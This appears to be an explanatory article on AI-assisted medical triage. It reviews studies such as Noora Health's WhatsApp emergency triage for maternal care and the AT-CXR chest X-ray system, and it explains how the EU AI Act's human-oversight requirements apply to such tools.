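With step-by-step reasoning, the model picked the right broad group of options 94.2% of the time, as often as the program did. Most of its mistakes were choosing the wrong option within the right group. The models in the study were small, with seven or eight billion parameters. Larger ones may follow written rules better, since GPT-5.2 reached 90% with a guideline to read. The clinicians' plans are also an imperfect standard, since a doctor can have good reasons to depart from a guideline.

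Lu and colleagues then tested the same program with worse inputs: a free-text summary and the model's estimate of the cancer's stage. Its agreement with the clinicians' plans fell from 67.0% to 24.7%. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the program did far worse with poor inputs than the model had done with good ones. The Swedish symptom checker was also vulnerable to poor inputs.

AI coding tools drafted the program's rules, which the researchers then checked, tested and froze. If the researchers missed a mistake in the draft, it would affect every patient the faulty rule applied to.

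### A service that uses this design

Noora Health, a non-profit, answers more than 50,000 medical questions a month over WhatsApp, mostly from new and expectant mothers in India and their families. Its nurses have to spot which of these messages describe emergencies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia et al., 2026) describes the system that has helped them do this since June 2026.

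A language model translates each message into English and picks out symptoms from a list of 184, using 745 examples of how patients phrase them. Clinician-written rules, initially 231 of them, then determine whether the message is an emergency. For example, reduced movement of the baby is an emergency in the second and third trimesters but not in the first. Nurses see the result and can overrule it.

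The team tested three versions on 427 real messages, 147 of them emergencies. The false alarm counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Version | Emergencies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier system: model with a list of danger signs** | 83 (56.5%) | 44 |
| **Model applies the written rules itself** | 123 (83.7%) | 87 |
| **Model records symptoms, rules decide** | 119 (81.0%) | 73 |

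The new system caught 36 more emergencies than the earlier one and raised 29 more false alarms, which is a good tradeoff by almost any standard. The improvement came from writing down the clinicians' knowledge, because a model that applied the written rules itself did about as well, and the differences between the last two rows could be due to chance.

Separating the rules from the model made mistakes easier to trace. When one pregnant woman reported a blood pressure of 167, the model correctly recorded severe high blood pressure, but the rule applied only to women enrolled as having high-risk pregnancies, and she wasn't. Clinicians can fix that by widening the rule. Another user asked what to do if an unborn baby had swelling on its lungs, and the model recorded that the mother had difficulty breathing, an error that no change to the rules would fix.

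By the time of the paper, the system had handled 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% of them. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms, compared with 38% in the test. The rate may be lower because everyday messages are easier to judge than those in the test. Nurses may also leave many false alarms unmarked, just as Dutch triage nurses often overruled their software without recording it. Nurses did not report more missed emergencies than before, but they may not have reported them all. Noora plans to check the accuracy of the nurses' corrections and to run a randomised trial of the whole WhatsApp service.

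Clinicians have added 48 rules since the launch, and Jagga and colleagues consider it an advantage that this doesn't require rerunning an expensive evaluation. However, a new emergency rule can cause false alarms, and without an evaluation nobody knows how many until nurses start to see them. Triage protocols have gradually come to assign higher urgency in this way.

The model takes over the nurse's task of entering a caller's answers. It can match an unusual phrase to a symptom without searching a menu, but it can't hear how ill a caller sounds. In Noora's system, it also doesn't ask for missing facts, so the rules may give the wrong answer if neither the message nor the patient's profile includes how far along a pregnancy is.

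### A model that chooses the next check

The designs so far run the checks in a fixed order. A developer can instead let a model decide, after each result, whether to run another check and which one. *AT-CXR* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 1,000 chest X-rays, half of which showed fluid in the lungs.

An image classifier first estimated the probability of fluid, and a second score measured how unusual the X-ray was. The system could then accept the classifier's answer or check it further by rerunning the classifier on slightly altered copies of the image or taking a vote among four classifiers. As a last resort, it could query a vision-language model, whose answer went to a person as a suggestion. One version ran these checks in a fixed order, from least to most computation, and stopped as soon as one was conclusive. In the other version, GPT-4.1-mini chose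 the next step.

| | Fixed order | Model-chosen order |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| **Errors among the 80% most confident answers** | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| **Average time per X-ray** | 1.5 seconds | 3.3 seconds |

The two versions differed in accuracy by about 15 X-rays in 1,000. Accuracy varied by three to four percentage points between the five rounds of testing, so the study gives little reason to prefer either version. The accuracy figures include suggested answers for X-rays that the system would have left to a person.

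The model had little room to do better or worse than the fixed version. A fixed rule barred both versions from accepting an unusual or low-confidence X-ray without a further check, and both based their choices on the same scores. The model therefore lacked the extra information that makes a nurse's override helpful.

The choice of the next check matters more in a conversation, because a patient may never mention a symptom unless someone asks, whereas an X-ray stays the same whichever test comes first. Like a nurse who picks an unsuitable flowchart, a model could choose questions that never uncover the danger. Srirag and colleagues' models gained nothing from the later parts of a conversation, which suggests they may be poor at deciding what to ask, although the study did not test that directly.

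The compulsory danger check at the start of the Netherlands Triage Standard suggests a compromise. An AI system could ask every user a short, fixed list of danger questions and let the model choose the rest. The model could still waste time or miss a less obvious problem, but it could not skip the most important questions.

### What EU law requires

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists AI systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for ambulances or triage emergency patients as high-risk. It is less clear whether the list covers a general chatbot that sometimes tells users how soon to see a doctor.

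Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality and keep automatic logs. Article 14 also requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, guard against overreliance, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation has postponed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but has not changed what they require on risk management, data and human oversight. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly buy time. A separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect on 2 August 2026. A triage tool that counts as a medical device must also meet the EU's medical device rules, which already apply.

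The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out human-written rules, so a computerised Manchester flowchart would probably fall outside the Act. Adding a language model to read patients' messages would probably bring the system under the Act, even if written rules still set the urgency.

A rule floor is compatible with Article 14 as long as it binds only the model. A ban on staff lowering ratings, like the one at some NHS Direct sites, would be hard to reconcile with their power to reverse the system's output. Staff also can't reverse mistakes they don't see. Noora's nurses answer both flagged and unflagged messages, so they have a chance to catch an emergency the system missed. If a service shows staff only the escalated cases, nobody can overrule a rating that was too low to escalate.
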